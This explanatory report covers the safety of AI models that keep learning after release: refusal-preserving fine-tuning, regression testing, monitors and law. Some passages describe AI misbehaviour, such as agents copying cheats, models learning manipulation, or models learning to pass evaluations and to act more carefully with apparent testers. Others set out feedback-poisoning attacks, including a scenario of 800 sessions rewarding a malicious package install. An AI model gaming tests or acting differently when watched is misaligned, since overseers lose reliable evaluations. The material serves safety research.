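Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated refusal as an old skill and tested whether continual-learning methods could preserve it. They gave a 7B Llama 2 model safety training on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on arithmetic, programming or the sentiment of film reviews. Without protection, the model gave unsafe answers to 66.0% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on arithmetic, 46.4% after programming and 6.2% after film reviews. The table compares the main methods on arithmetic. In the poisoned version, 10% of the training examples were harmful requests with harmful answers.

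| Method | Unsafe answers, clean data (%) | Arithmetic accuracy, clean data (%) | Unsafe answers, poisoned data (%) | Safe prompts refused, poisoned data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0 | 24.8 | 76.7 | 1.3 |
| DER (replay) | 0.5 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 14.4 |
| LwF (penalty on internal changes) | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| EWC (penalty on weight changes) | 44.8 | 23.8 | – | – |
| A-GEM (restricted updates) | 0.9 | 22.6 | 16.6 | – |
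| MagMax (merging of models) | 16.0 | 22.8 | – | – |

**Replay** mixes old examples into the new training data. DER also stores the scores that the safe model gave to each possible token, and trains the new model to reproduce them. Alssum and colleagues used 250 safety examples alongside 5,000 arithmetic examples, and even 50 kept the rate of unsafe answers at 3.5% with poisoned training data. The main drawback is overcaution: the model refused about one in seven of the prompts in the last column, which look dangerous but are harmless. Replay also requires the old data. A company can easily keep its own safety examples, but it may have promised to delete customers' conversations.

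Replay counters forgetting, but it can't cancel a reward that keeps paying for harm, as the earlier experiment with simulated vulnerable users showed.

**Penalties** discourage the model from moving away from a reference. EWC estimates how sensitive the old behaviour is to each weight and adds a cost to the training loss:

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\,F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{safe}}\big)^2$$

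Here $F_i$ is the estimated importance of weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A weak penalty protects little, while a strong one blocks learning. EWC had both problems, leaving 44.8% of answers unsafe after the arithmetic training and cutting accuracy from 20.7% to 8.5% in the programming experiment.

LwF instead keeps the model's internal state on each new example close to the safe model's, so it needs no stored data. It rarely refused safe prompts, but its rate of unsafe answers jumped to 55.6% when the share of harmful examples rose from 10% to 20%. DER held that rate to 4.8% even with 30% harmful examples. On each of the three tasks, LwF's rate was identical with no harmful examples and with 10%, which may be a reporting error.

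A penalty also needs a fixed reference to limit drift over many releases. If each version only has to stay near the previous one, small changes can add up without limit. A product that updates every five hours releases about 1,750 versions a year. But requiring every version to stay near the original eventually prevents the model from learning more.

**Restricted updates** rule out some changes. LoRA, a common way to save memory, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA reduced the early loss of refusals but protected less as the amount of data grew. It did not prevent the 66.0% in the table, since Alssum and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments.

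A-GEM checks each update against stored safety examples and removes the part that would make the model worse on them. Suppose the new task calls for a change of (1, −1) in two weights, and moving in the direction (0, 1) improves safety. A-GEM removes the second component and applies (1, 0). The method worked well on clean data but less well on poisoned data, where the new examples directly contradicted the old ones.

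Luo and colleagues' CPO penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Penalising changes to the same number of randomly chosen weights barely helped, which suggests that CPO finds weights that matter. CPO raised the average score on eleven other benchmarks from 59.5% to 64.3%, even though accuracy on one of them, a test of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 49.4%.

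**Provable bounds** guarantee that a model stays above a chosen accuracy on an old task after an update. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range for each weight such that the guarantee holds as long as every weight stays within its range. It checks this by passing the ranges through the network layer by layer to work out the worst possible output. Training can then change the weights in any way, provided that the software moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge. If the range is 0.45 to 0.60 and training proposes 0.70, the weight becomes 0.60. The guarantee holds even if an attacker supplied the new data.

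It covers only the behaviour that the developers specified, on inputs like those they tested. Because of sampling error, measured accuracy on 1,000 test examples must also be 3.9 points above the required level to certify that level with 95% confidence.

The larger drawback is that the model becomes less able to learn new tasks. In a test on handwritten digits, a model confined to its certified ranges reached 20% accuracy on the next task. It reached 73% when the researchers used a small sample of that task to decide which weights needed more room to change.

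The calculated worst case also becomes more pessimistic in deeper networks, which can leave the early layers almost unable to change. For language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues certified only a single layer that used fixed outputs from a larger model to classify text, for example as hate speech. The method cannot yet guarantee that a chatbot will keep refusing dangerous requests after an update.

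### Poisoning through ordinary use

Alssum and colleagues considered a customer who uploads a dataset, but an attacker needs only an account when a model is trained on feedback from its deployment. If accepted suggestions, ratings or replies become rewards, anyone who controls enough of them can influence the model that everyone else receives.

A large user base dilutes one person's influence on common requests, but not on rare ones. Suppose 200 people ask about an obscure software library during a training cycle, and an attacker opens 800 sessions about it, each time approving code that installs a malicious package. The attacker supplies 80% of the feedback on that library, and 800 sessions are hard to notice among millions. Limiting each account's contribution would help, but the attacker could get around the limit by opening more accounts.

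Self-distillation might make it easier for users to steer a model, because a reply can state exactly what the model should have written. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell benign from adversarial feedback, and warn that users could exploit continual personalisation to move a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour over time. They did not demonstrate an attack. They suggest adding principles to the prompt used to interpret the user's reply, so that the model disregards feedback that conflicts with those principles, but they did not test this.

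Filtering sessions one at a time can also miss a harmful pattern spread across them. *Safety Offset Learning* describes an earlier attack that encoded harmful requests and answers so that each training example sent to a fine-tuning service looked innocent.

### Could a model's goals change after release?

Some AI safety researchers argued in 2026 that a system which keeps learning could come to pursue different goals, as well as losing skills and refusals. They described three ways this might happen, though the evidence for each is uneven.

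One risk is *uncontrolled generalisation*. Before release, developers can choose the training tasks and remove those that reward bad behaviour, but after release, customers decide the tasks. An agent rewarded for closing sales might learn to manipulate people and then do the same in other work.

It is still conjecture that ordinary commercial use would give a model lasting new goals, but researchers have observed effects that could contribute to this. Two examples are emergent misalignment and the spread of OpenAI's goblins. *Safety Offset Learning* also cites work in which models acquired behavioural traits from seemingly unrelated data.

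*Reflection* is more speculative. An agent that thinks about its aims may decide that several of them are examples of one simpler principle. For instance, it might reduce honesty, kindness and caution to the prevention of suffering, then follow that principle even where it conflicts with them. People revise their values this way too, sometimes for the better. A system with lasting memory could store such a conclusion and act on it later.

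Critics reply that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without questioning the goal, and that developers can train agents not to question their instructions. The researchers answer that planning already involves asking whether an intermediate goal is worth pursuing. They argue that this habit might extend to the final goal, though no experiment has settled the question.

Values could also spread between copies that share a memory or receive the same weight updates. A value that gives an agent a reason to influence later copies would have an advantage over one that doesn't. Limited forms of spread have already occurred. Agents copied their teammates' accepted cheats in the experiments described earlier, and people have shared prompts that recreate a particular chatbot persona in new conversations. Neither case shows an AI system deliberately passing on a long-term goal.

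The researchers mainly propose keeping updates bounded and readable. A bounded update can move the system only a limited distance from the version developers tested. A readable update consists of text, such as a file of notes, so a person or a monitoring program can look for worrying conclusions and delete them. Changes to the weights, as in Cursor's loop, are much harder to inspect.

Both restrictions have drawbacks. Notes may be enough for most office work but not for the hardest research, which would give companies a reason to use unrestricted weight updates, at least internally. Text is also easy to copy, so an agent whose learned character is stored in files could spread without anyone stealing its weights.

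Developers could also repeat some of the character training that teaches a model how they want it to behave before every release. Frequent updates would then also improve safety, because a company could correct a newly discovered fault within hours. Alssum and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred examples can preserve refusals through one round of fine-tuning. They did not test hundreds of rounds, or whether the approach preserves anything as broad as a goal.

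## How can a model that keeps changing be tested before each release?

A company can repair a fault within hours only if it notices the fault, and frequent updates leave little time for testing. Developers normally train a model, freeze its weights, test it and then release it. Freezing the weights ensures that users get the same model the evaluators tested.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates what can happen without a freeze, using an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators confirm that CodeBot refuses to write malware. It then learns from its users. Those who object to a refusal are often security professionals with a good reason for asking, so giving way tends to earn approval, and CodeBot gradually refuses less. After six months, the evaluators' report no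 longer describes how CodeBot behaves, although nobody attacked the model.

Cursor's loop for Composer still freezes and tests each checkpoint, but the freeze lasts only about five hours. If outside experts took three weeks to probe a checkpoint for dangerous abilities, about 100 newer versions would have followed it by the time they reported. The software that monitors a model in use also goes out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate monitors on the tested version, so a monitor may keep flagging requests that the model has since learned to handle and miss faults that developed later.

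The safety policies of nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, address how often to evaluate models, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. How often a company needs to test depends partly on how small a change each test can detect.

### How small a loss can a test detect?

Suppose a company tests each release on 500 tasks and the model passes 60% of them. If the tasks are a random sample of the model's work, the score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/500}$, or 2.2 percentage points. When two models each attempt their own 500 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.1 points. To be significant at the 95% level, the difference must be at least

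$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.6\times0.4}{500}}\approx 0.061$$

or about 6 points. Even a model that is truly 6 points worse would fail this test only about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. A test with an 80% chance of catching a loss can do so only for losses of about 8.7 points or more.

Running many tests makes false alarms more common. With 20 independent test suites, a release that is no worse than its predecessor has a 40% chance of showing a significant loss on at least one. The company could require stronger evidence from each suite to bring that chance down to 2.5%, but then only losses of about 9.4 points or more would count as significant.

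The usual remedy is to give both models the same $n$ tasks and compare them only on the tasks where their results differ. If the old model alone solves $b$ tasks and the new one alone solves $c$, the difference in their scores is $(c-b)/n$, with a standard error of roughly $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. Suppose the old model alone solves 33 of the 500 tasks and the new one alone solves 17. The new model's score is then 3.2 points lower. That difference would not be statistically significant if the models had been tested on separate sets of tasks, but it is significant in this paired comparison, where the threshold is 2.8 points.

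| Comparison | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|
| Separate sets of 500 tasks | 6.1 |
| Separate sets of 5,000 tasks | 1.9 |
| Same 500 tasks, models disagree on 10% | 2.8 |
| Same 500 tasks, models disagree on 5% | 2.0 |

Pairing helps less when the model's results are erratic. If it has a 60% chance of solving each task, two attempts have different outcomes on 48% of tasks even when the weights are identical, and the threshold is 6 points again. Repeating each task several times averages out this noise and makes the comparison more precise for those 500 tasks, but it doesn't show whether they are typical of what users ask for.

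Cursor checks that a new checkpoint has no significant regressions. If "significant" means statistically significant, this check is easier to pass with a small, noisy test suite, which will rarely show a significant loss. A stricter rule would require evidence that any loss is smaller than a stated margin. To rule out a loss of 2 points when both versions score the same, a company would need about 4,600 tasks for each version, or about 960 if both versions run the same tasks and their results differ on 10% of them.

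Detecting rare but serious failures requires even larger tests. A model that complies with 0.5% of dangerous requests has an 8% chance of refusing all 500 in a test. Refusing all 500 only shows, with 95% confidence, that the model complies with less than about 0.6% of such requests.

### Small losses that add up

If each release made the model 0.1 points worse, five releases a day would cause a loss of 15 points in a month. Detecting a single 0.1-point loss would take about 1.8 million tasks per version if each version were tested on a separate set of tasks, so no practical test would stop any of these releases.

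Comparing each checkpoint only with its predecessor misses a gradual decline because the baseline gets slightly worse each time. Allowing a margin for losses has the same flaw. If each release may score up to 2 points below the last, five releases could lose 10 points without any of them failing the test.

A company therefore also needs to compare each checkpoint with a fixed reference, such as the last version that received a full evaluation. The total loss from the reference would reach the 6-point threshold after about 12 days. The company could detect the problem sooner from the trend across releases. In a week, 35 releases lose a total of 3.5 points, too little to detect by comparing the first score with the last. But the slope of a straight line fitted to all 35 scores has a standard error of about 0.04 points per release, so it would reveal a loss of 0.1 points per release about four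 times in five. This assumes that chance errors in the scores are independent, as they would be if every release attempted new tasks.

The company has to run the reference model again instead of relying on its old score. If a search tool or a grading program has changed since the old score was recorded, that score and the new model's score don't measure the same thing. Pairing also becomes less effective as the new model moves away from the reference, because the two models disagree on more tasks.

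*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for the planning software in driverless cars, scores each update against the checkpoint that was originally deployed, counts the cases that got worse and reports the worst stage in the sequence of updates. It also repeats the training with a different random seed, which helps separate the effect of update order from chance. None of the three earlier driving benchmarks it discusses does any of these things.

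Counting the tasks that got worse matters even when the average improves. Suppose that, on a 500-task test, a new version solves 40 tasks the old one failed but fails 30 the old one solved. Its score rises by 2 percentage points, but the product is worse for customers who relied on those 30 tasks. If most of them involve one programming language, the new version has a serious regression in that language that the average doesn't show.

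The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests *drift bounds*, which limit how far a model may move from its evaluated state before a new evaluation starts automatically. Choosing what to measure is difficult because a general measure of change might miss a collapse in refusals. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, refusals collapsed while other abilities changed much less.

The same essay suggests monitoring the internal mechanisms that produce refusals. This could be faster than trying thousands of prompts, and might reveal damage before behaviour changes. But a check that looked only for the refusal mechanism would have missed the damage in Guo and colleagues' model, where the mechanism survived but a stronger tendency to comply overrode it. According to the essay, tools for tracking such mechanisms through training are not yet mature.

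### Testing on real users

An A/B test measures performance on the work customers do, and a popular product quickly supplies large samples. If the share of Composer's edits that stay in the code rises from 70% to 71.6%, as in the earlier example, a company would need about 13,000 edits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points would take 3.3 million in each. Edits for the same user tend to resemble one another, so the real requirements are higher.

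Live tests can also contradict offline ones. *ContinualDrive* notes that scoring a planner's predictions against recorded traffic may give different results from carrying out its decisions, because the decisions change what happens next. A coding agent's commands likewise change the project that its later commands act on, so a log of another version's session can't show how the new version would have performed.

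But an A/B test, like an offline test, misses slow decline if it compares each release only with its predecessor. A company could detect the decline by keeping a small group of users on an old checkpoint for a month. An A/B test also misses the same problems as a reward based on user behaviour. If training has taught the model to please people in ways that harm them, counting satisfied users will favour the new version, as happened with GPT-4o.

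*Staged release* limits how many people a bad version reaches. The company gives the new version to perhaps 1% of users, looks for problems, and then increases the share. This takes more time than a fast update loop allows. Suppose a product handles a million sessions a day and a new fault appears in one session in 10,000. In five hours, a 1% release would cover about 2,100 sessions, with a 19% chance that the fault appears at least once. In a week, it would appear about seven times.

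Staging also makes it harder to keep training data on-policy. While 1% of users have the new checkpoint, the other 99% produce data from the old one. A company can train on the small sample from the new checkpoint, train on the old checkpoint's data, or wait until the new checkpoint reaches everyone. The small sample is poorly suited to a loop like Composer's, which needs large batches.

When a fault gets past the tests, the company can *roll back* to an earlier checkpoint. This is simple if it acts before the next update. If a week passes, it has to work out which of 35 releases introduced the fault. It could test the middle release, see which half contains the change, and repeat. This takes at most six tests if the fault persists once it appears and the test detects it reliably. The company could keep storage costs down by saving only the compressed differences between releases, the method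 Cursor used to send Composer 2's weights between data centres.

Restoring old weights doesn't undo everything a faulty version did. Its sessions may already be in the training data, and the next model could learn the fault from them, as happened when OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins. The company would have to remove those sessions and retrain from a checkpoint that predates the fault. It would also have to deal separately with any notes the faulty version wrote to users' memory files.

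### When the test becomes a target

If a company releases five times a day and runs the same test suite before each release, the suite influences about 150 decisions a month. Each decision can favour a version that happens to suit the suite's particular tasks.

Choosing the version with the highest test score is enough to inflate that score. Suppose a company trains 20 versions that would each pass 60% of tasks in the long run, and releases the one that scores highest on a 500-task suite. If their errors are independent, the winner will score about 64% on average, although it is no better than the others and would average 60% on new tasks. The inflation would be smaller for checkpoints from one training run, because they succeed on many of the same tasks and their scores therefore vary less.

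Developers can also use test results to choose what to train the model on. If a suite shows that the model is poor at database queries, they may write training tasks about them. The model may well improve, but its score on the suite now partly measures practice on similar questions. After many rounds, a high score is weaker evidence of how the model will do on tasks the suite leaves out.

When a model is trained on live use, tests can become training data. If testers probe the product from ordinary accounts, their sessions will enter the next training batch unless the company excludes them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a model that learns from being evaluated may learn to pass evaluations rather than to be safe. A model might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and be more careful with those than with other users' questions.

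To limit these problems, a company could test every release on one set of tasks and reserve a larger set for a monthly check. If the score on the release set has risen by 5 points and the score on the reserved set by 1, most of the apparent gain probably comes from fitting the release set. The reserved set also becomes less reliable, though more slowly, because developers act on each result. New tasks solve this, provided the company also tests the reference model on them.

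### Testing where a system may go

All these methods test a version that already exists. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should also study the *trajectories* of a system that learns after release, meaning the sequences of changes that different experiences could produce. After six months with different users, two copies of the same assistant may differ in what they can do and what they will refuse.

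One proposal is for evaluators to map the behaviours a system could develop, estimate how likely each one is, and forecast how a particular copy will change. The map is most useful against gradual harm from ordinary use. Forecasts matter more against an attacker, because they might show that a series of innocent-looking requests is pushing the system towards dangerous behaviour.

Evaluators would build the map in a *sandbox*, a controlled environment where many copies of the system learn in parallel over many sessions. The experiences could come from several sources:

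- Evaluators can write the inputs in advance, including hostile ones.
- Simulated users can react to what the system does, so that its behaviour affects what it encounters next.
- The system can choose some of its own inputs, for example by deciding which tool to use.

The evaluators would pause learning at regular intervals and run ordinary tests, so that the system doesn't learn from the tests. Repeating this would give them a series of measurements along each trajectory.

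Those measurements could then be used to train a *predictive monitor*. Each training example would contain the system's state at one point, the interactions that followed, and its measured behaviour afterwards. The monitor would learn to predict that behaviour from the state and interactions, and should also report how uncertain its predictions are. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context, but they do not test the full proposal.

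*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) already tests systems on a sequence of related problems, such as successive questions about one database. Some versions change the environment partway through, so the system must adapt again. The benchmark can test any combination of model and learning method, including one that stores notes or changes its weights. Systems score higher when they make good use of experience, but a safety sandbox would also have to test for experiences that make them worse.

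Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two fundamental obstacles. One is that a learning system may be chaotic, with tiny differences in its state or inputs growing exponentially. If two copies start 0.01 points apart on a test and the gap doubles with every update, it exceeds 10 points after ten updates. Measuring the starting state ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by only three or four updates. Weather forecasts have the same limit, even though the underlying equations are well known.

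A system may also have several *attractors*, patterns of behaviour that it tends to settle into and rarely leaves. Sandbox tests may reveal only the harmless ones. If none of 300 simulated trajectories goes wrong, evaluators can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% would, but only for experiences like those they simulated. If a million copies adapt separately, a 1% failure rate would mean that 10,000 of them go wrong. An attacker can also look for unusual inputs that the sandbox tests left out.

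Chaos and bad attractors are both easier to detect than to rule out. One pair of diverging copies is enough to show chaos, and one bad trajectory is enough to show a bad attractor, but ruling out either would require knowing every state the system could reach.

Pacchiardi and colleagues think better design could make these problems less severe. Some update rules bring nearby states closer together, which makes long forecasts possible. A system could stop accumulating experience once forecasts become unreliable, or a circuit-breaker could pause or reverse its learning. A system that avoids surprise is easier to predict than one that seeks novelty, but it may get stuck in a bad pattern. All of these measures depend on developers choosing to cooperate.

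They also respond to several objections:

| Objection | Their reply |
|---|---|
| General-purpose learning systems will always be chaotic or have several attractors | This may be true, but only experiments on current systems can settle it |
| Users already build agents that no one can test fully in advance | Such agents already learn within a session, so studying trajectories would help here too |
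| Output filters are enough | Filters catch clearly harmful outputs, but may miss new abilities and tendencies or detect them too late |
| Evaluators already explore possible behaviour by fine-tuning and attacking models | Current methods ignore what the system will experience after release |
| Evaluators can test after every learning step, as in traditional online learning | This is impossible when a general-purpose system learns separately for each user |

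The last reply is convincing for assistants that keep separate memories for millions of people. It is weaker for a loop like Cursor's, where everyone on Auto receives the same new checkpoint and the company already tests it. There, a sandbox would be most useful for studying what tests of a single release can't show, such as the effect of 100 further updates on the same reward. The main risk is that simulated users predict particular people's reactions poorly, as they did in *PRISM-X*.

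### What the law counts as a new model

Laws that require tests or disclosures for each new model have to define when an updated model counts as new. California's SB 53 covers *frontier models*, those trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

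The law doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires the large developers to explain in a published safety framework how they decide which models qualify, and to follow that framework. A company that updates its model every five hours would have to publish about 1,750 reports a year if every update counted, so it has a strong reason to choose a rule that counts fewer of them. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to loosen the rule without notice. Smaller frontier developers must also report on substantially modified models, but don't have to publish a rule for identifying them.

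The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act uses the same phrase as California's law and also leaves large developers to set their own criteria. A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

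Neither law specifies whether a developer should compare a modified model with its predecessor or with the last version it reported on. A company that always used the predecessor could change its model completely through small updates without ever publishing another report. Both laws count the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with those of the original training, but each update from a live loop adds little to the total. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. An update on 5 billion tokens to a model that uses 30 billion parameters for each token therefore takes about $10^{21}$ operations, and reaching the threshold would take about 100,000 such updates.

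The European Union's AI Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, differently from AI systems for high-risk uses such as hiring. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Its duties then cover only the modification. This threshold doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later changes are part of the same model's lifecycle, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), but the developer must still keep the model's technical documentation up to date. This interpretation comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which do not bind companies or courts.

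Compute is a poor measure of how much an update changes a model's behaviour. Training on the 100 examples that damaged refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiments took a negligible fraction of the original compute, too little to make anyone the provider of a new model.

Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system that may affect its compliance normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law's requirements. The European Commission's *Recital 128* makes an exception for changes from automatic learning after release if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. The provision itself, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, also requires the technical documentation to describe those changes. The EU adopted these rules in 2024 and amended the Act in 2026; Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on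 AI* (2026) marks the amendments.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called *predetermined change control plans*, which Congress authorised in December 2022. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The FDA reviews this plan together with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without applying again.

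For example, the maker of software that detects strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require every version, before release, to find at least 90% of strokes in a reserved set of scans, with no more false alarms than the original. The maker could release a version as soon as it met these conditions, but would need a new application for one that also looked for tumours.

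| Rule | What triggers new duties | Who sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A new or "substantially modified" frontier model | Large developers, in their published frameworks |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | A modification by another company using over a third of the original compute | The European Commission, in non-binding guidelines |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A change that may affect compliance and was not planned and assessed in advance | The provider, subject to the conformity assessment |
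| FDA change control plans | A significant change outside the authorised plan | The manufacturer proposes it and the FDA authorises it |

The FDA's approach allows frequent releases while holding a company to a fixed reference and a test that it can't loosen without permission. It works best when a product has one purpose and a measurable error rate. A chatbot has thousands of uses, and an update meant to improve one can alter others. A plan for such a model would have to limit unintended changes in its behaviour, including its refusals and its honesty with users.
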